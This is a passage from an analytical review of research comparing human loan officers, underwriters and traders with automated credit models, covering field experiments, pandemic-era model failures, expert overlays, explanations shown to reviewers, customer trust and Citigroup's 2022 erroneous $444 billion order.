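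He trained one model to predict repayment and a separate model for each officer to imitate how that officer set loan sizes from recorded facts. He treated the part of the loan size that the officer's model could not explain as soft information, which officers gathered from photographs and phone calls. This part also reflects the officers' moods and mistakes, but it did predict repayment.

Liu then used the repayment model to redistribute the loans without increasing total lending. Each month, the model reassigned the loan sizes that officers had chosen, giving the largest to the borrowers it rated safest, up to the amount each had requested.

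| Who set the loan sizes | Profit as a share of lending |
|---|---|
| Imitation of officers, recorded facts only | 14.0% |
| Officers, with soft information | 15.6% |
| Linear regression | 13.5% |
| Machine-learning model | 21.5% |

Soft information added at least 1.6 points, but the machine's better use of the recorded facts added 7.5. The failure of the linear regression suggests that the machine did better because it used 147 variables and their interactions, whereas each officer used 25 to 56 and mostly just added them up. The lender lost 16% of what it lent to the tenth of borrowers the machine ranked lowest and earned 28% on the top tenth. For the officers' own rankings, the figures were a 15% loss and a 17% gain.

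Officers also overreacted to striking figures, such as a large fall in cash flow, and gave those borrowers too little credit. More experienced officers seemed to overreact more. Chen and colleagues quote the remark "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model" as one example of algorithm aversion.

Yet the same striking figures led officers to spend longer on a file, 77 minutes instead of 68, and to gather soft information that predicted repayment better. In the published version, Liu (2022) describes such figures as "red flags" that show officers where to ask questions.

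Liu's comparison is better founded than Chen and colleagues', although it too covers only approved borrowers. Because officers varied in generosity and applicants reached them by chance, he could estimate how loan size affects repayment. Larger loans seemed to improve repayment, perhaps because they let a business make worthwhile investments. If that also holds in Zhejiang, the assumption of equal default could understate both the benefit and the harm of a generous officer.

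The two studies suggest that the model should weigh the recorded facts and officers should investigate what those facts leave unexplained. How the lender presents the model's answer may matter too. Yanting Chen and colleagues studied a lender that first gave officers credit scores as advice, then made the algorithm's decision the default and let officers override it. The advice did not reduce officers' bias between local and non-local borrowers, but the default reduced it substantially, with officers making only modest adjustments.

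## Automated and human underwriting of car loans, before and during the pandemic

In 2013, one of the ten largest US car lenders began randomly assigning applications to human underwriters or an automated system. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports that the automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the human underwriters' loans. By contrast, *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) finds no difference between automated and human underwriting before the pandemic, and more defaults on automated loans afterwards.

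### A lottery between underwriters and an equation

Most US car buyers who borrow do so through the dealer, who sends the application to several lenders and chooses among their bids. The lender in the experiment received about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships and gave each one an even chance of going to the automated system or to a human underwriter. About 140,000 became loans. The borrowers were subprime, meaning they had poor credit records. They paid about 19% interest on average, and 23% had defaulted by the end of the study.

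The automated system was simple. Jansen and colleagues describe it as an equation with coefficients from a regression that predicted default. Underwriters used the lender's guidelines to sort applicants into risk tiers, then set an interest rate suited to the tier. The researchers themselves used machine learning, for example to estimate future payments on loans that were still running. The gap in profit was almost the same among loans whose full term had ended, which required no such estimate.

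For every $10,000 invested, the underwriters' loans earned about $2,640 and the system's about $2,910. The system charged 0.44 percentage points more interest, which adds about $180 on a six-year loan of $10,000 if the borrower pays to the end, so higher rates can't explain the whole $270 difference. The system's loans also had a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower, although higher rates would normally attract riskier borrowers.

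Random assignment eases the selective labels problem because automated and human underwriting drew on the same pool of applicants and produced about the same number of loans. Indarte (2021), in a discussion also titled *Rise of the Machines*, wanted more evidence that the assignment was random, ideally a comparison of all applicants in each group, including those refused.

### Complex loans

The system's lead was largest among borrowers with low credit scores and high debt relative to income. The table divides borrowers into thirds on each measure and shows how much more profit the system made, in percentage points of the amount invested.

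| Credit score | High debt-to-income ratio | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Medium | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| High | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

In these figures, the lead among borrowers with the best scores was about half as large as among the riskiest. This suggests a weaker claim than the one in the published article's abstract, which describes the two methods as performing similarly on low-risk, less complex loans.

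Jansen and colleagues think underwriters have trouble weighing many facts at once. To test this, they measured a loan's complexity by how far a default model, fitted to more than 15 years of earlier loans, would be expected to miss on a loan of that kind. The system's lead grew with complexity. But complexity is hard to separate from risk. If a borrower's true chance of default is p and the model predicts exactly p, the average miss is still

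p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p),

which is 0.095 for a 5% risk and 0.48 for a 40% risk. The lead did still grow with complexity when Jansen and colleagues allowed for predicted risk, which supports their explanation.

The tiers may also have limited how well the underwriters could price loans. Suppose one tier covers applicants with a default risk between 15% and 30%. An underwriter who follows the guidelines charges them all about the same, which is too little for the riskiest and too much for the safest. The safest may then accept a rival's offer, leaving the lender with the riskier ones. The equation can give each applicant a different price. Some of the system's advantage may therefore come from replacing a coarse rule with a finer one, rather than from removing human judgment. The underwriters were also slightly less consistent. Their interest rates differed from what the recorded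 facts would predict by about 0.06 standard deviations more than the system's did.

### The 125% limit

The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate for loans to high-risk borrowers that exceeded 125% of the car's value. The higher rate made the lender's bid less attractive to the dealer. On a car worth $16,000, a high-risk borrower could borrow up to $20,000 on ordinary terms.

Underwriters had a reason to favour loans just under the limit. According to Indarte, the lender paid them an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly sum that depended on how their loans performed. With a risky borrower at 124.9%, they could make a competitive bid, win the contract and still obey the rule.

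The figures fit that account. The underwriters' loans just below the limit went to borrowers with weaker credit, including more past bankruptcies, yet carried lower interest rates. The system's profit was 7.5 points higher than the underwriters' on loans just below the limit and 2.3 points higher on other loans near it. Its three-year default rate was 9 points lower than theirs on loans just below the limit and about 1 point lower on the others. Jansen and colleagues found no sign that underwriters had overstated the value of cars to get loans under the limit. The underwriters seem to have chosen risky loans that already qualified, or that the dealer could make qualify.

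The limit was an expert constraint, and it worked badly because the penalty for exceeding it jumped at a single point. A rate that rose steadily with the loan-to-value ratio would have given underwriters little reason to prefer a ratio of 124.9% to one of 125.1%.

Indarte suggests that complex loans might also be easier to manipulate, in which case the complexity results would be further evidence about the effects of pay. She proposes checking whether underwriters approved loans just under the limit more often when the loans were complex. If they did, the lender could recover part of the lost profit without automation by changing how it pays its staff.

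### Comparing loans on either side of a credit score

Khoei used the loan records that US lenders must publish when they sell bonds backed by car loans. These records show whether a person or an automated system underwrote each loan. Some lenders, such as Capital One and Ford Credit, automated nearly all their underwriting, while others, such as Nissan Finance, sent many applications to credit analysts. These applications were not chosen at random. Analysts judge only the ones that the system refers to them, so automated and human-underwritten loans go to different borrowers, and a simple comparison of the two would be misleading.

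At two lenders, the share of automated loans jumped at particular credit scores. At Nissan, it rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen, it rose by 20 points at 660 and by 24 points at 700. Borrowers with scores of 719 and 721 are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their default rates might be due to automation.

Suppose the automated share of loans rises from 30% to 40% at a threshold, and the default rate just above it is 0.5 percentage points higher than expected from the borrowers' scores. Only the extra 10% of loans can explain the difference, so automating a loan must have raised its chance of default by 0.5 / 0.10, or 5 points. This division also magnifies errors. If something else at the threshold changed the default rate by 0.1 points, the estimated effect would shift by a full point.

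Khoei applied the method to about 180,000 new-car loans within 20 points of a threshold. The table gives her estimates in percentage points, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from her results.

| Default within | Automated minus human, before the pandemic | Change in that gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | +1.3 (−4 to 6) | +3.6 (−1 to 8) |
| 24 months | +0.5 (−8 to 9) | +9.1 (1 to 17) |
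| 36 months | +1.6 (−11 to 15) | +14.3 (2 to 26) |

She concludes that the two methods performed alike in normal conditions and that automated underwriting then deteriorated sharply. The first conclusion is too strong, since the ranges include large differences in either direction. The second rests on effects that are very large for a group in which only 2.7% of borrowers defaulted within 36 months.

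A general fall in defaults could explain much of the apparent deterioration. Before the pandemic, 2.5% of borrowers just below the thresholds and 1.8% of those just above defaulted within two years, a gap of 0.7 points. Khoei's averages imply that the combined rate then fell from 2.1% to about 0.6%. If it fell in the same proportion on each side, the gap would have shrunk by half a point, to about 0.2 points, without any change in the quality of underwriting.

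Khoei's calculation lets defaults vary with credit score but assumes that this relationship stayed the same throughout, so it could count the lost half point as an effect of automation. She estimates that crossing a threshold raised the automated share by 5.6 points during the pandemic. Dividing half a point by 0.056 gives about 9 points, almost exactly the effect she reports. Her checks for diverging trends before the pandemic would not reveal this problem. She also finds that the gap narrowed in the third year and suggests that lenders had updated their models by then, but the gap would also narrow if defaults returned to normal.

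### Lenders with and without underwriters

Khoei's other test uses 4.45 million loans and compares lenders that automated everything with lenders that kept some underwriters. After the pandemic began, defaults at the fully automated lenders rose relative to the others by 1.2 points within 12 months, 1.9 within 24 and 2.6 within 36. The one-year effect was 2.6 points larger among borrowers with below-median credit scores and 0.8 points larger among those with below-median incomes.

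These effects are a more believable size, but the two groups of lenders started with very different default rates. Before the pandemic, 0.4% of borrowers at the fully automated lenders defaulted within a year, compared with 2.5% at the mixed lenders. Khoei's averages imply that the rate across all the loans later fell by about three-quarters. If each group's rate fell by that proportion, the automated lenders' rate would drop by 0.3 percentage points and the mixed lenders' by 1.9. The automated lenders would then seem to have done 1.6 points worse, although both groups had improved by the same proportion. Khoei compares borrowers with similar scores and incomes in the same period, which should remove some of this distortion but probably not all of it.

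Her results are therefore weak evidence that automated underwriting became less accurate. A better test would compare proportional changes in defaults and let the effect of credit scores vary over time.

### What the underwriters changed

Khoei's explanation is still plausible. Government payments and paused loan repayments had raised many people's credit scores without making them safer borrowers. A credit analyst in April 2020 could see that a hotel worker with a score of 710 might soon lose her job, while a model trained on earlier years would treat her like anyone else with that score.

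She infers that underwriters became more cautious, because after the pandemic began their loans were smaller than automated ones and covered less of the car's value. The evidence is strongest for the loan-to-value ratio. Loans underwritten by humans also seem to have had shorter terms, but that difference is not statistically significant. The estimated differences are again too large to take literally. For example, the estimated gap in loan-to-value ratios is 57 percentage points, when the average ratio was 102%.

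This kind of caution helps even if an underwriter can't tell which borrowers will lose their jobs. Suppose a borrower wants $20,000 for a car worth $20,000, and the underwriter offers $17,000. The monthly payment falls by 15%, and if the borrower defaults, the lender is more likely to recover its money by selling the car. But some borrowers will go to another lender. Khoei measures defaults, not profits, so we can't tell from her results whether the caution was worth the lost business. Defaults fell so low that some of the caution may not have been worth it.

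Automated loans also became more expensive relative to those underwritten by people. Khoei thinks lenders were charging for the extra risk of relying on a model they no longer trusted. If so, people still exercised control over the automated loans by changing the price of all of them. The higher payments could have caused some of the extra defaults.

### Why lenders moved so few cases to people

Managers who distrusted their models could have sent more applications to underwriters, but Khoei reports a shift of only 2.6 percentage points. That figure is uncertain because her table labels it as a result for the fully automated lenders, which had no underwriters. Her chart of the whole market shows a nearly constant automated share from 2018 to 2022.

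Khoei attributes the small size of the shift to a shortage of staff. Before the pandemic, mixed lenders automated about 76 of every 100 loans and left 24 to human underwriters. Moving another 10 to the underwriters would have raised their workload by about 40% while offices were closed. New underwriters take a long time to train, and experienced ones still have to learn a lender's policies and its dealers. Khoei has no staffing figures for these lenders, but she cites research showing that mortgage lenders also struggled to add loan officers during the pandemic.

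A lender that relies on human review in a crisis therefore has to hire staff beforehand and pay them in years when they may add little. Changing a rule is much cheaper. Managers who expected layoffs could have lowered the maximum loan-to-value ratio on every automated loan within a day, without waiting for new repayment data or hiring anyone. But the same limit would have applied to the hotel worker and to a nurse with the same score, unless the rule also accounted for the applicant's industry.

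### Do the two studies conflict?

| | Jansen and colleagues | Khoei, near the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 2013–2018 | 2018–2022 |
| Average interest rate | 18.9% | 3.3% |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 23% by the end of the study | 2.7% within three years |
| Applications that people handled | Half, chosen at random | Those the system referred |
| Automated minus human default rate before the pandemic | −1.6 points | +1.6 points (−11 to 15) |

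The estimates for normal conditions don't conflict, because Khoei's range easily includes the experiment's result. She gives a different reason: Jansen and colleagues found little difference among borrowers with high scores. But a score that is high in a subprime sample may be low at Nissan, and the system still had a lead in profit in the top third.

People also did different jobs in the two settings. In the experiment, underwriters handled a random half of the applications, including thousands of routine ones on which they had little to add. Analysts at Khoei's mixed lenders received cases that fell outside the system's limits for automatic approval or contained inconsistent data, such as a Social Security number that did not match the address, and they could call the dealer to resolve the problem. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether referring difficult cases to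 people is worthwhile, beyond its finding that underwriters did worst on complex ones.

The studies disagree more about risky borrowers. In the experiment, the system did best on borrowers with low scores, but Khoei finds that fully automated lenders did worst on them during the pandemic. Both findings could be right if the pandemic made recorded facts a poorer guide to these borrowers in particular. But defaults among risky borrowers could also fall the most, so the distortion in Khoei's comparison of lenders would be greatest for them.

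### Online lenders in March 2020

Some lenders stopped lending in response to the pandemic. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025), in *Models behaving badly*, studied a US website that passes small businesses' loan applications to dozens of online lenders. These lenders use statistical models to make decisions and collect little soft information. In March 2020, applications more than doubled at their peak and the applicants' credit quality improved. Yet by the end of the month, loan offers had fallen to less than a tenth of their peak.

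Ben-David and colleagues found that lenders barely changed their terms for businesses that were more exposed to the pandemic, and did not shift credit towards applicants with higher scores. If the models had adapted, one would expect tighter terms and more lending to safer applicants. The researchers conclude that lenders kept using their existing models until they recognised that these no longer worked, and then switched them off.

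*Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2021, revised 2022), an earlier version of the study, instead attributes the drop in lending mainly to a loss of funding. Online lenders have no deposits, so they borrow from banks or sell their loans to investors, and both sources can fail when existing loans lose value. A typical lender kept lending at its February level and then suddenly stopped. Lenders with the riskiest customers tended to stop first, while more cautious lenders kept making offers to applicants the others had turned down.

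Managers might suddenly turn off a model because they no longer trust it or because they have nothing left to lend. The order in which lenders stopped suggests that they ran short of money, although models of very risky borrowers may also have become unreliable sooner. Banks kept lending to small businesses, but they had both deposits and personal knowledge of their customers, so their record doesn't show which explanation is right.

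Comparing banks with one another removes much of the difference in funding. *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi, 2025) matches information on which Italian banks had invested in AI for credit scoring with loan records from the year before and the year after the pandemic began. Ruzzier (2025), discussing the paper at a Bank of Spain conference, describes its question as whether AI scoring changes the extra support that banks give long-standing customers in a crisis. The study tracks loan volumes and interest rates, so it does not measure how accurate the banks' forecasts were.

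### Adding judgment to a bank's expected losses

Banks also need forecasts for loans they have already made. Accounting rules require them to set aside money for the losses they expect, an amount called a provision. A model usually calculates it as

expected loss = chance of default × share of the loan lost in a default × amount owed.

If managers think the model has missed something, they can add an amount to its figure by hand, which bankers call an overlay. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of business loans, and its model predicts that 2% will default and that the bank will lose half of the money on each defaulted loan. The provision is $10 million. Hotels owe $100 million of the total, and managers expect 12% of them to default, rather than 2%, because travel has stopped. They add $100 million × 10% × 50%, or $5 million.

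An overlay doesn't change the model or the individual loan decisions, and it takes a few people rather than a department of underwriters. It is also easier to check than an override of a loan decision, because the bank eventually sees what happens to every loan in its portfolio. For example, an overlay might raise a model's loss forecast from $10 million to $15 million. If losses come to $18 million, the overlay reduced the error from $8 million to $3 million, but if they come to $8 million, it increased the error from $2 million to $7 million.

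One crisis provides only one such test, however, and a sensible overlay can turn out badly. In Khoei's data, the share of new-car borrowers who defaulted within a year fell from about 1.9% before the pandemic to about 0.5% for loans made afterwards, although most people had expected the pandemic to cause a wave of defaults. A lender that had raised its expected losses on the later loans because of layoffs would have made its forecast worse, even though its managers would have been right about the layoffs.

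Managers may also choose the size of an overlay for reasons other than accuracy. A large overlay in a good year lowers reported profit and leaves a reserve that they can release in a bad year. A bank can limit this by requiring them to record each overlay's reason, calculation and end date, and by comparing past overlays with the losses that followed.

### Giving the expert more weight in unfamiliar cases

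Park, Megahed and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Experts' Judgment into Machine Learning Models*, propose a method for automatically setting how much to rely on an expert. A problem in selling IT services prompted the work. A model predicted with more than 90% accuracy whether a company would win a contract, but at very high prices the predicted chance of winning sometimes rose with the price, which no salesperson would believe. Past bids included few such prices, so the model had almost no data to learn from in that range, and a test on ordinary bids could not expose the fault.

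Their method first estimates how well the training data represent a new case. It uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces artificial records and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Through this contest the pair learns what ordinary combinations of facts look like. The method then blends the two opinions. In its simplest form, such a blend is

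final forecast = r × model's forecast + (1 − r) × expert's forecast,

where r is near 1 for a familiar case and near 0 for an unfamiliar one. If a model gives a borrower a 4% chance of default and the expert's rule gives 12%, the blend is 4.8% when r is 0.9 and 10.4% when r is 0.2.

Black and Litterman's portfolio method also blends an expert's view with a model's, but it relies on the expert to state her own confidence. Here the weight depends on the data, so an expert can't gain influence by being overconfident. She also supplies her judgment in advance as a formula, so the method can handle thousands of unfamiliar cases without more staff.

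Park and colleagues tested their method on artificial data and on two real problems, one of them in finance. The blended forecasts came much closer to the experts' judgment, with a loss of accuracy that they describe as minimal. This shows that the expert's influence did little harm to accuracy, but not that it improved the forecasts. The measure on which their method did best combines accuracy with agreement with the expert, so a forecast can score higher by agreeing with the expert even when the expert is wrong. A better test would use unfamiliar cases whose outcomes later became known.

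The pandemic also exposes a gap in the idea. An applicant in April 2020 with a score of 710, a steady income and no late payments looked just like thousands of earlier borrowers, but how well those facts predicted repayment had changed. A method that uses only those facts would set r near 1 and rely on the model. The small businesses in Ben-David and colleagues' study even had better credit than before.

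A lender could partly close the gap by including facts about the economy, such as weekly unemployment claims, when it measures how familiar a case is. Every application in April 2020 would then look unfamiliar, so the expert's formula would largely replace the model's forecast for all of them. Whether that helped would depend on the formula. A formula that predicted many more defaults because unemployment had soared would have overstated the risk of the car loans in Khoei's data.

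## Showing reviewers the model's reasons, and customers the human's role

Park and colleagues' method fixes in advance how much weight an expert's judgment gets. A lender can instead show its staff why the model made a recommendation and let them decide whether to believe it. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) tested this in a field experiment where people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together.

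The experiment had four versions, in which information about the applicants was either limited or rich and evaluators either saw the algorithm's reasons or did not. The joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone, by an amount that varied across the versions.

In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it was usually sensible. The gains came from the few cases in which it was wrong and an evaluator corrected it.

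### Better-aimed overrides

When the only choices are to approve or refuse, an override is right exactly when the model is wrong. If a hypothetical model decides 90 of 100 applications correctly, an override would be right for only the other 10.

| Overrides | Mistakes corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 10, chosen at random | 1 | 9 | 82 |
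| 10, well aimed | 7 | 3 | 94 |
| 30, including every mistake | 10 | 20 | 80 |

Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them correct a mistake. Even a reviewer who spots every mistake can override too often, because once all ten mistakes are corrected, any further override changes a correct decision. Wang, Zhang and Lu found that disagreement had a nonlinear effect, and Lu says that too much of it made decisions worse.

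Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made their overrides more selective (third row of the table), though not much more frequent. They could see when a recommendation did not fit the reasons given for it, which the researchers call "self-contradiction". For example, a model might recommend refusing a courier and list his steady income and low debts among the main factors. Those facts normally count in an applicant's favour, so the evaluator has a specific reason to doubt the refusal. Without the list, she might override it on a hunch or not at all. Fixing the direction of each factor's effect, which is another form of transparency, would prevent some of these contradictions.

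*The Power of Disagreement* reports that the evaluators and the algorithm disagreed more when they simply made decisions in different ways, but that these differences did not improve their joint decisions.

### Which mistakes became rarer

A lender can err by approving someone who defaults or by refusing someone who would have repaid. According to Lu, the evaluators reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing bad approvals. They corrected particular cases and did not change the general standard for approval.

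Whether that was profitable depends on the cost of each mistake. At the earlier figures of $200 earned on a repaid loan and $1,000 lost on a default, ten rescued applicants who repay earn the lender $2,000, and two extra defaults cancel that gain. An increase of two defaults could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The ten applicants benefit from their loans either way.

Any count of wrongful refusals is subject to the selective labels problem, because a lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. Lu does not explain in the interview how the team dealt with this. The lender may have approved everyone for a time, whatever the evaluators recommended. If the evaluators instead judged old loans with known outcomes, the fall in wrongful refusals may not extend to the weaker applicants the lender had already turned away.

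Reviewers in other settings may correct the opposite mistake. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, an AI system's advice to invest had no significant effect on investment experts. They doubted that the system could use tacit knowledge, so when it recommended investing, they examined the aspects of the investment that require such knowledge. Reviewers like these would catch some bad investments but would be less likely to question a mistaken recommendation against investing.

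### What the reasons were worth

Two of the same researchers measured the benefit in a separate experiment with a microlender in China. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, varied whether evaluators worked with the model, whether they saw its reasons and how much they knew about each applicant. The short version of the file had 12 facts, such as income and payment history. The long version had 60 more, including online shopping, phone use and how often the applicant visited malls or hospitals. W. P. Carey News' *Better together* (2025) gives these default rates:

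| Who evaluated the applications | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The lender's staff, before it introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone, long file | 10.6% |
| Model alone, long file | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the model and its reasons, long file | 3.1% |

The model accounts for 5.4 points of the 7.5-point difference between the second row and the last, and the evaluators account for the other 2.1. The evaluators beat the model only when they had both the long file and the reasons.

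Lu and Zhang argue that people stop judging quickly and by habit when they see a long file together with a list of reasons. An evaluator who sees an unfamiliar fact among the reasons connects it with other facts she had overlooked, and some of those connections reveal a mistake. Online gaming was one such fact. The model relied on it heavily, and its decisions were biased by gender because men play more than women. The bias shrank when evaluators saw the reasons and reconsidered.

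A default rate doesn't count wrongful refusals, though. Suppose the model approves 1,000 applicants and 52 default. Evaluators could lower the rate to 3.1% by refusing 22 of the defaulters and nobody else, which would save the lender $22,000 at the earlier prices. They could also reach 3.1% by refusing 27 defaulters and 173 people who would have repaid, which would leave the lender $7,600 worse off. Lu's finding about wrongful refusals makes the first possibility more likely here, but it comes from the other experiment.

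### When reasons don't help

Untrained people seem to get much less from a model's reasons. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a 2022 pilot study, 121 members of the public judged loans with a model's advice. Their over-reliance, meaning how often they followed wrong advice, was 62.0% without an explanation, 62.5% when they saw which facts lay behind the advice, and 70.9% when they saw the outcome the model predicted. With about 40 people in each group, the rise to 70.9% could be due to chance.

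Seeing a model's reasons can also mislead experienced staff. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) describes an experiment with 156 counsellors at six job centres in the European Union, who used a model to predict which people would be out of work for a year or more. At three of the centres, chosen at random, counsellors also saw the model's reasons. They made worse decisions when those reasons included a fact that clashed with their existing beliefs, apparently because it drew their attention away from the rest of the file. A clash with the evaluator's beliefs differs from a contradiction within the model's own reasoning, but both feel like grounds for an override. With only six centres, other differences between them may have affected the result.

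*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes research by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000. They often chose not to learn why an AI system had flagged one borrower as riskier than another, even though the answer might have revealed that race or gender played a part. If a lender provides the reasons only on request, then, few reviewers may ask for them, and those who don't ask may be the ones who gain most from not knowing.

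### A banker in the loop, seen from the customer's side

Customers rarely get to examine a model's reasons, but they may care whether a person was involved in the decision. *Do Customers Exhibit Algorithm Aversion in Bank Loan Approvals?* reports experiments in which customers generally preferred decisions by human loan officers, whom they saw as more humane and trustworthy. Involving staff could therefore benefit a bank even if they don't improve the model's accuracy.

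*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) studied both reviewers and customers at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans from a peer-to-peer lending platform. It used seven facts about each loan, including the interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation, and had an AUC of 0.71.

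In the first stage, 27 bankers each judged ten loans twice, before and after seeing the network's risk estimate. They had the final say, and earned €10 if a randomly chosen recommendation proved correct. Seeing the estimate raised the share of their recommendations that agreed with the network's from about 58% to 70%.

The bankers' final recommendations were right 3 percentage points less often than the network's. This result implies a 95% range from roughly 8 points worse to 2 points better, so a moderate loss is quite possible, although Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice because the difference is not statistically significant. The bankers saw the same seven facts as the network and never spoke to a borrower, so they had little soft information to contribute.

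### The same advice under a different label

In the second stage, the researchers offered ten of the loans to customers visiting two branches. For each loan, customers had €100 to invest or keep, and decided first without advice and then with it. Some customers, chosen by lottery, received the real proceeds of one decision. The researchers randomly divided the 130 customers in the final analysis into three groups. One group received the network's advice, labelled as coming from an AI. The other two received the bankers' most common final advice, labelled for one group as coming from a banker with an AI and for the other as coming from a banker, with no mention of the AI.

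On four of the loans, the network and the bankers had given the same advice, so only the stated source differed. The table shows the share of customers' decisions that agreed with the advice.

| Source, as described to customers | Before they saw the advice | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68.9% | 68.3% |
| Banker working with an AI | 65.5% | 79.2% |

Advice from the AI did not change the overall level of agreement, while the same advice from a banker with an AI raised it by 14 points. After adjusting for differences between customers and loans, Yang and colleagues estimated the effect of the banker's involvement at 15.5 points. The effect was 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for safer ones, though the 9-point effect could be due to chance.

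Customers did not seem to value the combination of banker and AI itself, since they followed the advice about as often when they thought it came from a banker alone. However, the descriptions differed in more than the adviser's name, because customers with a banker also learned that the banker's pay depended on advising them well, while the AI group learned nothing comparable.

The researchers removed most of these differences in an online experiment with 87 people. Everyone got the same advice on the same ten loans, with similar descriptions, and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. The banker's involvement still raised agreement, but by 7 points rather than 15.5. Before learning who would advise them, participants guessed that a banker alone would be right less than 70% of the time.

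Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to emotional trust, meaning that people felt more comfortable relying on a person when they were unsure what to do. Of the five explanations they tested, emotional trust was the only one for which the banker's effect clearly grew with uncertainty. That makes it the best candidate, though one positive result out of five is not strong evidence.

### What the trust was worth in euros

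Yang and colleagues report that customers with a banker and an AI earned 44.92% more after receiving advice than customers with the AI alone. This figure greatly overstates the gain in euros because it comes from an analysis of the logarithm of each payoff plus one. On that scale, losing the whole €100 scores 0, keeping it 4.6, and doubling it 5.3, so avoiding a default counts for far more than finding a profitable loan.

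Three of the ten loans defaulted. Under the study's formula, the other seven paid between €117 and €231 for each €100 invested.

| What the customer does | Average payoff per loan | Average score on the log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Invests in all ten loans | €111.6 | 3.53 |
| Follows all the bankers' advice | €111.2 | 4.32 |
| Follows all the network's advice | €107.5 | 4.30 |

By the log scores, a customer who followed the bankers would have earned 119% more than one who invested in everything, but in euros she would have earned slightly less. The bankers steered her away from two of the three loans that defaulted, but also from the most profitable loan, which went to a self-employed borrower at 18.25% interest.

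Across all three groups, the average payoff fell from €115.15 before the advice to €110.82 after it. Payoffs also became less variable, and a cautious customer might accept an average loss of about €4 in exchange. But because the average payoff fell, greater willingness to follow the advice can't have been worth close to 45%.

On an average loan, a customer who followed the bankers' recommendation got €10.78 more than one who did the opposite. If the banker's involvement made people 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice on every loan, it would add roughly 0.155 × €10.78, or €1.67, to the average payoff, an increase of about 1.5%.

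### If the advice had been bad

Seeing the model's reasons gave reviewers a way to find its mistakes. Customers learned only that a banker had been involved, which didn't help them judge whether a particular recommendation was right. Yang and colleagues warn that customers' extra trust would do harm if the advice were bad.

The study could not test it well. Its main estimate rests almost entirely on the four loans for which both groups received identical advice, and that advice was right every time, so following it more often was bound to improve decisions. In the online experiment, participants received the bankers' advice on all ten loans, including three on which it was wrong. The experiment's overall result is consistent with people trusting the banker whether the advice was good or bad, but it could also come mainly from the seven loans on which the advice was right.

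The next table assumes that a banker's involvement makes customers 15.5 points more likely to follow any recommendation, good or bad.

| Advice | Correct recommendations | Effect of the extra trust on the average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The bankers' actual advice | 7 of 10 | +€1.67 |
| The network's actual advice | 7 of 10 | +€0.52 |
| The bankers' advice with one more mistake | 6 of 10 | −€1.74 |
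| The opposite of the bankers' advice | 3 of 10 | −€1.67 |

The additional mistake in the third row concerns a loan to an engineer for renovations, which turned €100 into €210. The network advised against the loan, but the bankers overruled the network. If they had followed its advice on that one loan, their recommendations would still have been right more often than wrong, but customers would have lost money by trusting them more. The number of correct recommendations is a poor measure of the harm because missing this loan would have cost €110, while missing the safest one would have cost €17.

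Customers' trust also did not depend on what the banker had done. They read that a banker had made the final recommendation, but could not tell whether that banker had studied the loan or, as regulators worry, simply approved the model's answer. A bank could tie trust more closely to quality by showing customers how often its bankers' past recommendations were right and what the results were in euros, next to the same figures for the model alone. Customers at this bank would have learned that its bankers were about as accurate as the network, and could have decided how much they valued a person's involvement.

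## Hard limits and dismissible warnings in trading: Citigroup, 2022

On a trading desk, a person often gives the order and software carries it out, so controls may need to catch the person's mistakes. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Preset limits blocked more than half of the order, and the trader dismissed the warnings about the rest.

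The algorithm that then sold the shares followed a fixed rule rather than a learned model. It divided each order into small pieces according to how many shares usually trade at each time of day, and it worked as intended.

Two UK regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices behaviour in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of large firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the morning in detail, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also covers four years of earlier problems with the firm's controls.

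### From $58 million to $444 billion

A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader set out to hedge part of the resulting risk by selling a basket of European shares. The tool that could have worked out the basket was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system at 08:54. The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each worth about $7,684.

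The trader then checked a field that multiplies the number of units by the index price. A data feed had failed, so the system used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 alerts, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which no trader could override, and the rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once without reading them. The most useful soft block applied to any basket above $100 million, but its alert was at the bottom of the list and gave no amount, only the message "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader dismissed the soft blocks, then clicked "OK" on a final box that gave the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

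| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
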